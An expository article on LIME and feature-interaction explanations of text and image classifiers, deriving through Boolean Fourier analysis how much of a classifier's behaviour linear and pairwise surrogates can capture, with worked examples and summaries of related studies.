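# Linear local explanations (LIME) and feature-interaction explanations of text and image classifiers

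## How linear and interaction explanations are built

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction of a classifier, a program that assigns a text or an image to a category. It hides parts of the input at random, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a linear formula with one weight per part. A large positive weight marks a word or an image region that pushes the output up. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) still counts it among the widely used ones. LIME is appealing partly because it only requires running the classifier, without access to its internals.

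A linear formula cannot represent the joint effect of two words, such as "not" and "bad". Interaction explanations follow the same procedure but add terms for pairs, triples or larger groups of parts. The extra terms can make the formula match the classifier more closely, but estimating them takes more classifier runs, and the reader has more numbers to interpret.

### From an input to a function on masks

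*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches for interactions in long inputs. Its running example is a sentence from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". Each of the six words is a feature, which is a unit of the input that the method can hide or show. To hide a word, Kang and colleagues replace it with a mask token, a placeholder that shows a language model only that a word was there. They track the classifier's raw score for "positive review", before it is converted into a probability. The score is positive when every word is visible and turns negative when "never" is hidden.

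One example uses a photograph of a dog with a basketball. Asked what the photograph showed, LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images, replied that a dog was playing with a basketball. The features are patches of the image. Because the model produces a sentence rather than a class score, the explanation uses a single number that measures how probable the original answer remains under the model when some patches are removed.

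A mask is a list with a zero for each hidden feature and a one for each visible feature. Hiding only "never", the third of six words, gives the mask (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1). Six words allow 2⁶ = 64 masks, and a hundred image regions allow about 10³⁰. For a fixed input, each mask produces one altered input, for which the classifier outputs one number. The value function *v* maps each mask to that number. The explanation methods use only *v*, so the same algebra applies to reviews and photographs.

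Two decisions go into *v* before fitting starts, and both affect what an explanation can find. One is how to divide the input into features. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how LIME's standard code for text treats each distinct word as a feature and removes all its occurrences together. For images, the code groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into small connected regions called superpixels, each of which counts as one feature. Superpixels suit natural scenes better than printed pages. Telnoff and colleagues compared superpixels with boxes drawn around the printed text, using a classifier of scanned documents from a collection where many pages carry an identification code that reveals the class. In 15 of the 60 pages they checked, the explanation built on text boxes ranked the code as the most important region. For those 15 pages, the superpixel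 explanation placed the code in its top five only 5 times, and in the other 10 the code's average rank was about 39. The classifier was the same throughout, but the superpixels blended the small code into its surroundings.

The other decision is how to hide a feature. LIME's text code deletes the word, while *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyses a version that replaces it with a token for unknown words. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the region. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) also lists blurring the region and filling it with samples from a generative model. According to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), LIME's image code fills each hidden superpixel with its own average colour by default. The paper points out that if a region already looks much like its replacement, its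 weight can be near zero even though the classifier relies on it. A patch of even blue sky would be an example, since hiding it barely changes the image.

None of these options is neutral, because an explanation describes *v*, which combines the classifier with a way of cutting up the input and a way of hiding parts of it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods, including LIME, by how they remove features, which output they study and how they summarise each feature's influence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that no method of this kind is free of assumptions.

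### Fitting the linear explanation

LIME begins by sampling masks, by default 5,000 for a text and 1,000 for an image. The text code randomly picks how many distinct words to remove, then picks which ones. The image code keeps each superpixel with probability one half. LIME then runs the classifier once on each masked input, which counts as one query, and stores each mask with the classifier's output.

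Next, each mask gets a weight based on how close it is to the original. In the default code, this weight depends only on the share of features hidden and falls as that share grows. For a six-word text, the weight is 0.94 for a mask that hides one word, 0.50 for one that hides three and 0.06 for one that hides five. The masks and their weights make up the neighbourhood, the region around the input where the explanation is supposed to hold.

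The fit itself is an optimisation. LIME looks for the function *g* that solves

$$\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(v(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 \;+\; \Omega(g)$$

where *z* runs over the sampled masks, π(*z*) is the closeness weight, *G* is a family of simple functions and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. The first term is the weighted loss: it grows when *g* misses the classifier's output, and it grows most when the miss falls near the original input. Ribeiro and colleagues took *G* to be the linear functions and set the penalty to infinity whenever more than *K* features had non-zero weights, so that the reader never faces more than *K* of them. Solving that problem exactly is intractable. They approximated it by choosing *K* features with the Lasso, a form of regression that drives many weights to zero, and then refitting those features by ordinary weighted least squares. The released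 code defaults to ridge regression, which shrinks weights without eliminating them. Garreau and Mardaoui note that the shrinkage hardly matters when masks greatly outnumber features.

The resulting function is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for *v*. A surrogate with a constant and one weight per feature is a first-order explanation. When the closeness weights are nearly equal and each feature is visible half the time, a feature's weight is the average output over masks that show it minus the average over masks that hide it. The display highlights the words with the largest weights, or the superpixels with the largest positive weights, usually five. In one of the original examples, Google's Inception network labelled an acoustic guitar as electric, and the highlighted regions pointed to the fretboard as the reason.

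Ribeiro and colleagues described two ways this can fail. First, the chosen features may be unable to express what the model responds to. A model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro" responds to the tint of the whole image, which no list of superpixels can express. Second, if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating how well the surrogate fits and showing that estimate to the user. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) follows this suggestion, computing the surrogate's fit for each image and interpreting the importance maps in light of it.

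The warning matters more for masks than the word "local" suggests. A smooth curve looks straight if one zooms in far enough, but masking has a smallest step. In the film review, that step is hiding one word, which already reverses the classifier's prediction. Narrowing the neighbourhood further can make the explanation worse, because nearly all the weight then falls on the unaltered input and the fit may return only zeros.

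Shapley and Banzhaf values are first-order scores, like LIME's weights. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. For a classifier, features are revealed one at a time in random order, and a feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is revealed. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that LIME's regression yields exactly these values if one drops the penalty and changes the mask weights. The new weights are heaviest on masks that hide almost everything or almost nothing, and they force the surrogate to match *v* when all features are hidden and when none are. The Banzhaf value averages the change a feature makes over all combinations of the other features, each counted equally. The same regression yields it when every mask has the same weight. Both values give one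 number per feature, so neither has a separate term for joint effects.

### Adding pairs and triples

To see what a joint effect is, keep four words of the review visible and vary only "never" and "fails". Compare the output with both words shown to the outputs with each shown alone, and correct for the output with neither:

$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first}) - v(\text{second}) + v(\text{neither})$$

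This is the second difference, which is the effect of adding "fails" when "never" is present minus the effect of adding it when "never" is absent. If the two words contribute independently, those effects are equal and the second difference is zero. More generally, an interaction is the part of a group's joint effect that its smaller subgroups do not account for.

Suppose the classifier gives +1 with "never" and "fails" both hidden, −1 with only "never" shown, −2 with only "fails" shown and +3 with both shown. The second difference is 3 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 7. With equal weight on the four masks, the best linear surrogate is −0.75 + 1.5 × never + 0.5 × fails, where each word is 1 if shown and 0 if hidden. Adding a pair term gives 1 − 2 × never − 3 × fails + 7 × never × fails.

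| "never" | "fails" | Classifier | Linear surrogate | With pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | +1 | −0.75 | +1 |
| shown | hidden | −1 | +0.75 | −1 |
| hidden | shown | −2 | −0.25 | −2 |
| shown | shown | +3 | +1.25 | +3 |

The linear surrogate has the wrong sign in the first two rows. Its weights are also misleading, because both are positive, even though "fails" is a negative word. Kang and colleagues report that real first-order methods also assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" in the sentence. The surrogate with a pair term is more sensible, because either word alone lowers the score and the pair term adds more than the two words subtract.

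Features have a positive interaction, or synergy, when their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative interaction, or redundancy, when it is less. In the dog photograph, Kang and colleagues found positive interactions between patches of the dog and patches of the ball, as one would expect if the answer depends on having both. They found negative interactions between different parts of the dog, since each part adds less once another is visible.

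The second difference in the example assumed that the other four words stayed in place. Hide "impress" as well, and it may take another value. Measuring that change leads to triples. The third difference for features *i*, *j* and *k* is the second difference of *i* and *j* with *k* shown, minus the same second difference with *k* hidden. Written out, with the remaining features held fixed, it is

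$$v(ijk) - v(ij) - v(ik) - v(jk) + v(i) + v(j) + v(k) - v(\text{none})$$

If answering a question requires three sentences, and a model scores 1 when all three are visible and 0 otherwise, then the second difference for the first two sentences is 0 when the third is hidden and 1 when it is shown. The third difference is the change between these values, which is 1. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, give the rule for groups of any size, which alternates plus and minus signs in the same way. Getting a single number for a pair or triple still requires averaging over the states of the other features, and the named interaction scores differ in how they average.

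The surrogates line up as follows, with *z*ᵢ equal to 1 when feature *i* is visible:

$$g_1(z) = a_0 + \sum_i a_i z_i$$

$$g_2(z) = b_0 + \sum_i b_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} b_{ij} z_i z_j$$

$$g_3(z) = c_0 + \sum_i c_i z_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij} z_i z_j + \sum_{i<j<k} c_{ijk} z_i z_j z_k$$

The first is LIME's form, and the others are second-order and third-order explanations. A pair's coefficient enters the sum only when both its features are visible, and a triple's only when all three are. Tsai and colleagues fit such surrogates by the same weighted least squares as the linear one, adding columns to the regression for the feature groups. Each line uses different letters for its coefficients because adding pair terms can change the single-feature weights. For example, the weight of "fails" went from +0.5 to −3.

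The number of coefficients grows quickly with the surrogate's order and the number of features. For 20 features, the first-, second- and third-order surrogates have 21, 211 and 1,351 coefficients; for 100 features, they have 101, 5,051 and 166,751. A third-order surrogate can reproduce *v* exactly if *v* contains no interaction among more than three features, and *TT-FSI* (2026) states this property for any chosen order. A surrogate with a term for every possible group of features matches any value function, but it needs as many coefficients as there are masks, so it is no simpler than the value function itself.

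An interaction explanation also doesn't have to include every pair of features. SPEX keeps only a small set of feature groups, which can be any size, and writes its surrogate in Fourier terms, a different coding of the same masks. In a later account of the method, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) justify this approach by observing that, in the models they study, few interactions have much influence and those that do mostly involve few features. Where this holds, a short list of groups can replace the enormous full list.

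### Measuring the match to the classifier

The pair surrogate in the table fits perfectly, but that is weak evidence in its favour. It has four coefficients for four masks, so it could have fitted any four scores. The same danger exists on a larger scale whenever a surrogate has many terms and is judged on the masks used to fit it. The fairer test is to draw fresh masks, query the classifier on them and compare its outputs with the surrogate's predictions. The usual summary is R squared:

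$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \bigl(v(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2}{\sum_z \bigl(v(z) - \bar v\bigr)^2}$$

where *v̄* is the average output over the test masks. The fraction compares the surrogate's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the average. A value of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than the constant. The score can also fall below zero, as Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, point out, when the surrogate does worse than the constant. Kang and colleagues compute it on 10,000 random test masks per input and average over inputs. This is the main sense of faithfulness in work on interactions: how well the surrogate predicts the value function on masks it has not met. In the toy example, where the four masks are all there are, the linear surrogate scores 0.17 and the surrogate with a pair term scores 1.

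R squared depends on the value function and neighbourhood used. Telnoff and colleagues applied LIME to the same classifier on scanned documents and report average R squared values of 0.39 and 0.22 with two kinds of superpixel and 0.56 with text boxes. A low score can therefore mean that the classifier combines its evidence in a non-linear way or that the regions were badly chosen, and it is not possible to tell which from R squared alone.

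Predicting outputs is also a stricter test than identifying the right features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, so that they knew which words mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of them on average. This is good evidence that LIME's weights identify the relevant words, but much weaker evidence that their sum gives the right output when several words are removed together. The toy surrogate, for example, gives both "never" and "fails" non-zero weights but still predicts badly.

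An explanation can describe a classifier accurately and still conflict with human intuition. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. The classifier relied on words including "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. A reader who marked the explanation down for naming irrelevant words would have been mistaken, because the classifier did use them.

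They then deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students with training in machine learning said they trusted it, and 12 of the 27 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME highlight the background, 3 still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

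## What the best linear fit keeps and what it discards

In the toy review with "never" and "fails", the linear surrogate had an R squared of 0.17. More queries would not have raised it, because the fit already used all four masks. For any value function, there is a limit to the R squared a linear surrogate can reach. Adding terms for pairs of features, then for larger groups, can raise this limit but never lower it. If every mask counts equally, the limit is the share of the variance in the classifier's output that comes from groups of features up to the largest size the surrogate includes.

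When every mask counts equally, each feature is visible with probability one half, independently of the others. Such masks are called uniform. The formula also assumes plain least squares, with no closeness weights, no shrinkage and no limit on the number of features. LIME departs from these conditions, more for text than for images, so its numbers differ somewhat from the ones below.

### Splitting the output by group size

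The derivation comes from the analysis of Boolean functions, the mathematics of functions whose inputs are strings of zeros and ones. It starts by recoding the mask. Let *x*ᵢ be +1 when feature *i* is visible and −1 when it is hidden. For a group *S* of features, multiply the codes of its members. The product is the parity of the group: +1 if an even number of members are hidden and −1 if an odd number are. In the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell (2021) shows that every function of a mask equals a weighted sum of parities, and that only one set of coefficients works:

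$$v(x) = \sum_{S} c_S \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

This is the Fourier expansion of *v*. The sum runs over all groups of features, including the empty group, whose parity is always 1. To find a coefficient *c*_S, multiply the output on each mask by the parity of *S* and average over all masks. For the toy review, the expansion is

$$v = 0.25 + 0.75\,x_{\text{never}} + 0.25\,x_{\text{fails}} + 1.75\,x_{\text{never}}\,x_{\text{fails}}$$

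With both words visible, every code is +1 and the terms add up to 3, as they should.

The useful property of parities is that any two different ones are uncorrelated. Multiply the parities of two groups, and each feature that belongs to both drops out, because its code squared is 1. What remains is the parity of the features that belong to only one of the groups. Over all masks, that parity is +1 exactly as often as −1, so it averages zero. If one squares the whole expansion and averages over masks, all the cross terms therefore vanish, and the average of *v*² equals the sum of the squared coefficients. This is Parseval's identity. The coefficient of the empty group is the average output, and setting it aside leaves the variance:

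$$\operatorname{Var}(v) = \sum_{S \neq \varnothing} c_S^2 = W_1 + W_2 + \dots + W_n$$

The Fourier weight at degree *k*, written *W*ₖ, is the sum of the squared coefficients of all groups with exactly *k* features. Dividing it by the variance gives those groups' share of the variance. In the toy review, *W*₁ is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 and *W*₂ is 1.75² ≈ 3.06, so single words account for 17 per cent of the variance and the pair for 83 per cent.

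The zero-and-one coding lacks this property. A product such as *z*₁*z*₂ is correlated with *z*₁, since it can only be 1 when *z*₁ is 1. This is why adding the pair term to the surrogate changed the weight of "fails" from +0.5 to −3. In the parity coding, adding other terms doesn't change the coefficients of single features. The two codings still describe the same surrogates, because substituting *z*ᵢ = (1 + *x*ᵢ)/2 turns any formula with terms up to pairs into another such formula, and likewise for larger groups. Kang and colleagues built SPEX on parities partly because an earlier algorithm that searched for interactions in the zero-and-one coding had failed in practice, due to the correlated terms amplifying noise.

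### The best surrogate of each order

Take any surrogate *g* of order *k*, and write *g*_S for its coefficients in the parity coding. Applying Parseval's identity to the difference between *v* and *g* gives the mean squared error:

$$\operatorname{E}\bigl[(v-g)^2\bigr] = \sum_{|S| \le k} (c_S - g_S)^2 + \sum_{|S| > k} c_S^2$$

The choice of *g* affects only the first sum, which is zero when *g* has the same coefficients as *v*. The best surrogate of order *k* therefore copies the expansion of *v* for groups of up to *k* features and drops everything above. Its error is the Fourier weight above degree *k*. Bun (2022), in *Spectral Concentration and Learning*, gives this proof and describes the surrogate as a projection, like the shadow of a vector on a plane. Dividing by the variance gives R squared:

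$$R^2_k = \frac{W_1 + \dots + W_k}{W_1 + \dots + W_n}$$

The R squared of the best linear fit is the degree-1 weight divided by the total weight above degree 0. Adding all pairwise interaction terms to the fit raises R squared by exactly the degree-2 share of that total, and adding all three-way terms raises it by the degree-3 share.

The result is older than LIME and comes from game theory, where players joining a coalition correspond to features becoming visible. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, derive the R squared formula and credit Hammer and Holzman (1992) with linking the best linear fit to Banzhaf values. The Faith-Banzhaf scores that Tsai and colleagues discuss come from the same least-squares problem with larger groups of features included.

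Marichal and Mathonet also describe what the best fit preserves without using parities at all. A linear surrogate has the right average output and, for each feature, the right average effect of revealing it. A second-order surrogate also has the right second difference for each pair, averaged over all states of the other features. Write *a*ᵢ for the linear weights and *d*ᵢⱼ for these averaged second differences. Revealing a feature moves its code by 2, from −1 to +1, so a single feature's Fourier coefficient is *a*ᵢ/2 and a pair's is *d*ᵢⱼ/4. Hence

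$$R_1^2 = \frac{\sum_i a_i^2}{4\operatorname{Var}(v)}, \qquad R_2^2 - R_1^2 = \frac{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}{16\operatorname{Var}(v)}$$

A pair of features needs an averaged second difference twice as large as a single feature's weight to account for the same amount of variance. But pairs far outnumber single words in a long text, so small pair effects can still add up.

The formula extends to surrogates like SPEX's, which keep only selected groups. Because parities are uncorrelated, including a group raises R squared by its squared coefficient divided by the variance, whichever other groups are present. The best 20-term surrogate therefore keeps the 20 groups with the largest squared coefficients. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, build on this by letting the user decide which groups count as readable. These could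 be single features only, all pairs, or all pairs plus one group of four that makes sense to a person. They stress that the remainder is real behaviour of the classifier for which the surrogate has no terms, not just fitting error.

### Simple rules and their R squared

An AND of two features outputs 1 when both are visible and 0 otherwise. Its expansion is (1 + *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂)/4. The three non-empty groups have equal coefficients, and two of them are single features, so the linear R squared is 2/3. The surrogate is −0.25 + 0.5*z*₁ + 0.5*z*₂. It predicts 0.75 when both features are visible, 0.25 when one is, and −0.25 when neither is, so it is off by 0.25 on every mask.

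An AND of three features has seven non-empty groups with equal coefficients, made up of three single features, three pairs and one triple. The best linear fit has an R squared of 3/7, and adding the pairs raises it to 6/7.

An exclusive-or outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is visible. Its expansion is (1 − *x*₁*x*₂)/2, which has no single-feature terms, so the best linear fit has an R squared of 0 and gives both features a weight of 0. Revealing a feature raises the output by 1 when the other is hidden and lowers it by 1 when the other is visible, so its average effect is 0. A reader of the linear explanation would conclude that neither feature matters, even though hiding or revealing either one always changes the output.

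| Rule | Linear weights | R squared, linear | R squared with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two | 0.5 each | 2/3 | 1 |
| OR of two | 0.5 each | 2/3 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 each | 0 | 1 |
| AND of three | 0.25 each | 3/7 | 6/7 |
| Majority of three | 0.5 each | 3/4 | 3/4 |

A linear explanation can give the same weights to classifiers that combine features differently. Suppose one classifier labels a photograph "birthday party" only when both the cake and the candles are visible (AND), and another does so when at least one of them is (OR). Under uniform masks, the linear explanation gives cake and candles weights of 0.5 each in both cases. Only the constant term differs, −0.25 for the AND and +0.25 for the OR, and LIME's display of highlighted regions omits it. A third classifier that adds half a point for each object also gets weights of 0.5, with an R squared of 1. A reader therefore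 cannot tell from the weights alone whether two features are jointly necessary, interchangeable or independent. Adding a pair term distinguishes the three cases, since its coefficient is +1 for the AND, −1 for the OR and 0 for the sum.

The majority rule, one of O'Donnell's running examples, outputs 1 when at least two of three features are visible. Its variance comes entirely from the single features and the triple. Any two features do interact, but their second difference is +1 when the third feature is hidden and −1 when it is visible, so the interaction cancels on average. Adding pair terms therefore does not improve the linear fit, even though the fit misses the triple, so a lack of improvement from pairs does not prove that a linear surrogate has captured everything.

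The linear fit is worst for large AND rules. With *p* features, the linear R squared is *p*/(2^*p* − 1), which is 0.16 for five features and about 0.01 for ten. Adding pairwise terms raises these to 0.48 and 0.05. Bun points out that under uniform masks a large AND is nearly constant. With ten features, the output is 0 on 1,023 of the 1,024 masks, so a surrogate that always predicts about zero has a tiny average error. The one exception is the mask that hides nothing, which is the input being explained. There the classifier outputs 1 and the best linear surrogate outputs 0.01.

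Zhang and colleagues call an explanation "efficient" if it matches the classifier exactly at the given input, and "consistent" if it uses the same formula on every mask. In their example, a system recommends 4 units of insulin for a patient with three positive tests and explains this with weights of 1, 1 and 2. A doctor would expect 2 units if the last test were negative, but the system might recommend 3. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can always be readable, efficient and consistent. This nearly restates what it means for a classifier to be more complicated than its explanation, but it is useful for comparing methods. Shapley values are efficient but may fail on other masks, while the least-squares fit under uniform masks is consistent but may not match the original prediction.

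### Why "bad" looks almost harmless

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the phrase "not bad" a score of +1. It gives −2 when only "bad" is visible, −0.5 when only "not" is visible, and 0 when neither is. The linear weights are +1.25 for "not" and −0.25 for "bad".

| "not" | "bad" | Classifier | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 0 | −0.875 |
| shown | hidden | −0.5 | +0.375 |
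| hidden | shown | −2 | −1.125 |
| shown | shown | +1 | +0.125 |

The second difference is 1 + 0.5 + 2 + 0 = 3.5. The squared Fourier coefficients are about 0.39 for "not", 0.02 for "bad" and 0.77 for the pair, so the linear fit has an R squared of about 0.35.

Revealing "bad" lowers the score by 2 when "not" is hidden, which is the word's effect by itself, and raises it by 1.5 when "not" is visible, which is its contribution to this phrase. Its weight is the average of these two effects, −0.25, which makes "bad" look mildly negative and easy to ignore even though it has a large effect on every mask. "Not" has effects of −0.5 and +3, which average +1.25. Both weights are correct as averages, but neither equals the word's effect in any mask.

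It would be wrong to say that the linear fit simply misses the interaction. Part of the interaction ends up in the weights. Marichal and Mathonet give the exact rule, in terms of the coefficients *b* of the full zero-and-one formula that reproduces *v* on every mask:

$$a_i = b_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{j} b_{ij} + \tfrac14 \sum_{j<k} b_{ijk} + \dots$$

where the sums run over the pairs, triples and larger groups that contain feature *i*. Each feature absorbs half of every pair coefficient it belongs to, a quarter of every triple coefficient and an eighth of every coefficient for a group of four. For "bad", this is −2 + 3.5/2 = −0.25, and for "not" it is −0.5 + 3.5/2 = +1.25. The two halves of the pair coefficient add up to the whole, so the weights correctly sum to +1, the difference between the full phrase and the empty one. What the surrogate gets wrong is where the change occurs. It is too low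 by 0.875 on the full and empty phrases and too high by the same amount on each word alone.

Garreau and Mardaoui tested this absorption by running LIME's image code on a picture of a handwritten digit, with a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel in a marked shape is bright. If the shape crosses several superpixels, the detector is an AND of those superpixels, because blacking out any of them breaks the shape. The rule above predicts a weight of 1/2^(*p*−1) for each of *p* superpixels. The results of five runs, each with 1,000 masks and LIME's default closeness weights, were close to this, so the idealised formula worked well here even though LIME does not weight masks equally.

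Because the weights shrink, a display of the top-ranked regions can omit superpixels that the prediction depends on. Suppose six superpixels are jointly necessary for an output of 1, and a seventh adds 0.05 regardless of the others. Each of the six gets a weight of about 0.03, so the seventh ranks first, and a display of the top five regions leaves out two of the six.

For text, Mardaoui and Garreau studied a rule that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". They proved that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so one can work out the weights for such a rule term by term. Under uniform masks, "food" gets 0.75 and the other two words get 0.25 each. The linear fit has an R squared of 0.73, and adding terms for pairs of words raises it to 0.93. LIME's text code samples masks differently, so its weights are not exactly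 these, but in 100 runs on a review with 35 distinct words, "food" still had the largest weight, "about" and "everything" had smaller positive ones, and the remaining words were near zero. Mardaoui and Garreau also proved that when a rule requires several words together, LIME gives those words large positive weights, while the weights of all other words shrink as the text gets longer.

### A test on models with known effects

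One way to check additive explanations is to apply them to models whose inner workings are known. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, generated 2,000 random formulas, each a sum of terms. Some terms used one feature and others combined two or three, as in *x*₁ + log(*x*₁*x*₄). Each term's correct contribution to a prediction is its value. The paper compared these contributions with those reported by LIME, SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating Shapley values) and three other methods.

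An additive method reports no contribution for a pair of features, so Carmichael and Scheirer grouped terms that share features and compared totals. If the model had a term for features 1 and 2 together, they compared it with the sum of the method's contributions for feature 1 and feature 2. This test is lenient because, in the masking setting, the linear weights add up to the right total whenever no interaction involves more than two features, as they did for "not bad". For an AND of three features, the weights add up to 0.75 instead of 1.

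Even so, the errors of all five methods grew as the formulas had more features, more interactions and larger interactions. SHAP was the most accurate overall. LIME's results on the synthetic formulas are hard to interpret because it failed to explain many of them. It appeared to improve on formulas with many features only because the ones it could explain were simpler.

Carmichael and Scheirer also trained additive models on real data and measured the explanations' errors by cosine distance, which is 0 when the contributions are in exactly the right proportions. On three tables of housing, criminal justice and credit data, SHAP's distance was never above 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. On images of handwritten digits, the distances were 0.05 for SHAP and 0.25 for LIME. Both methods assign one number per feature, so the lack of interaction terms cannot explain most of the gap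 between them. Carmichael and Scheirer attribute the errors to the methods' assumptions, including local linearity, and to settings that need tuning for each model. LIME also works differently on tables, where it varies the numbers instead of hiding features. The growth in error with larger interactions agrees with the algebra, but the size of LIME's errors in this test is weak evidence of how accurate its weights are for text and images.

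For each dataset and model, they also checked whether the methods that predicted the output better, as measured by R squared, had more accurate contributions. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.20 to 1.00, so a high R squared does not guarantee accurate contributions.

### The same measure inside language models

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured the share of higher-order effects directly. Their features are components learned by sparse autoencoders, rather than classifier inputs such as words or image patches. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of many components, few of them active at a time. For each prompt, Ma and colleagues removed random subsets of the 16 most active components and recorded a measure of the model's behaviour, such as how strongly it preferred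 the correct form of a verb. The algebra is the same as for masked words, with components in place of words.

Ma and colleagues' measure, the SAE Additivity Residual, is the fraction of variance that the best surrogate of a given order leaves unexplained. Under uniform masks, the first-order residual is the Fourier weight above degree 1 divided by the variance, which equals one minus the linear R squared. They estimated the residuals by fitting each surrogate on 256 subsets and testing it on 128 others, so the reported values also include some error from fitting with limited data.

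The main experiments covered three models and six behaviours. The median first-order residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082 across the 18 combinations, which corresponds to a linear R squared between about 0.92 and 0.98. Pairwise interactions accounted for 87 per cent of the residual for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, but only 28 per cent for comparing numbers in Gemma-3 4B.

Ma and colleagues then tested whether first-order explanations are worse when the residual is larger. They measured fidelity by how well the surrogate ranked the test subsets from lowest to highest output. In Mistral-7B, the rank correlation was 0.994 for the tenth of prompts with the smallest residuals and 0.941 for the tenth with the largest. A linear surrogate can therefore rank subsets very well even among the prompts where it fits worst. Across prompts, residual and fidelity were negatively correlated in 17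 of the 18 combinations, with a correlation of −0.6 or stronger in 14. Some of this correlation is expected, because they computed both quantities on the same test subsets and proved that the residual sets an upper limit on a weighted count of ranking mistakes. The result is better seen as a check that the residual works as intended than as an independent discovery.

Adding pairs raised the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996 and improved it in all 18 combinations. A surrogate with more terms might do better just because it is more flexible, so Ma and colleagues replaced the pairs with an equal number of randomly chosen triples. The pairs did better in every combination. However, the pairwise surrogate has 137 coefficients, compared with 17 for the first-order one, so it needs more data. With 160 subsets for fitting, pairs improved the ranking in only 9 of the 18 combinations, and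 improving all 18 took 224 subsets. Adding terms can lower the R squared of an actual fit, even though it never lowers the highest R squared possible.

Interactions mattered much more in another experiment, where Ma and colleagues added 16 fixed directions to the internal activity of Llama-3.1 8B in 1,024 combinations, rather than removing components. The output was the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The first-order fit left a residual of 0.64, and adding pairwise terms reduced it to 0.39, which raised R squared from about 0.36 to 0.61.

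The choice of features also affected the result. Ma and colleagues mixed the 16 components of each prompt into 16 new ones that together carried the same information and had the same total. The first-order residual rose in all 18 combinations, including from 0.02 to 0.12 for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B. A low residual therefore depends on the features as well as the model, much as LIME's R squared on scanned documents depended on how Telnoff and colleagues divided the page.

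The low residuals in the main experiments probably do not carry over to input features. Those experiments removed components late in the network, where little computation remained. In eight of nine comparisons between an early and a late layer, the residual was larger at the early one. For a simple copying task in GPT-2 Small, it was 0.30 at layer 4 and 0.01 at layer 10. Words and image patches enter before the first layer, so the whole network can combine them.

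## How the choice of masks and output scale changes the answer

The R squared values for the simple rules above assume masks that hide half of the features on average. Masks should hide fewer features when the explanation is meant to be accurate near the original input. Hiding fewer features or replacing probabilities with another output scale changes both the weights and the R squared, even though the classifier stays the same.

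### Hiding fewer features

Suppose each feature stays visible with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the classifier is an AND of *k* features. Revealing one feature changes the output from 0 to 1 only if the other *k* − 1 are already visible, which has probability *p*^(*k*−1). Because the features vary independently, this average effect is also the feature's weight in the best linear fit. Each entry of the mask has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so each feature adds *p*^(2*k*−2) × *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance that the surrogate explains. The output is 1 with probability *p*^*k*, so its variance is *p*^*k*(1 − *p*^*k*). Adding up the *k* contributions and dividing by that variance gives

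$$R^2_{\text{AND}} = \frac{k\,p^{k-1}(1-p)}{1-p^k}$$

An OR outputs 0 only when all its features are hidden, so it is an AND of hidden features with the output flipped. Flipping the output doesn't affect R squared, so the same formula applies with *p* replaced by 1 − *p*.

| Features in the rule | AND or OR, *p* = 0.5 | AND, *p* = 0.9 | OR, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
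| 3 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.80 | below 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.59 | below 0.001 |

When most features are visible, a linear fit approximates synergy (an AND) well and redundancy (an OR) badly. Hiding any member of an AND breaks it, and masks rarely hide two members at once. An OR barely changes when one member is hidden and drops only when all of them are hidden together, which a sum of separate effects cannot express.

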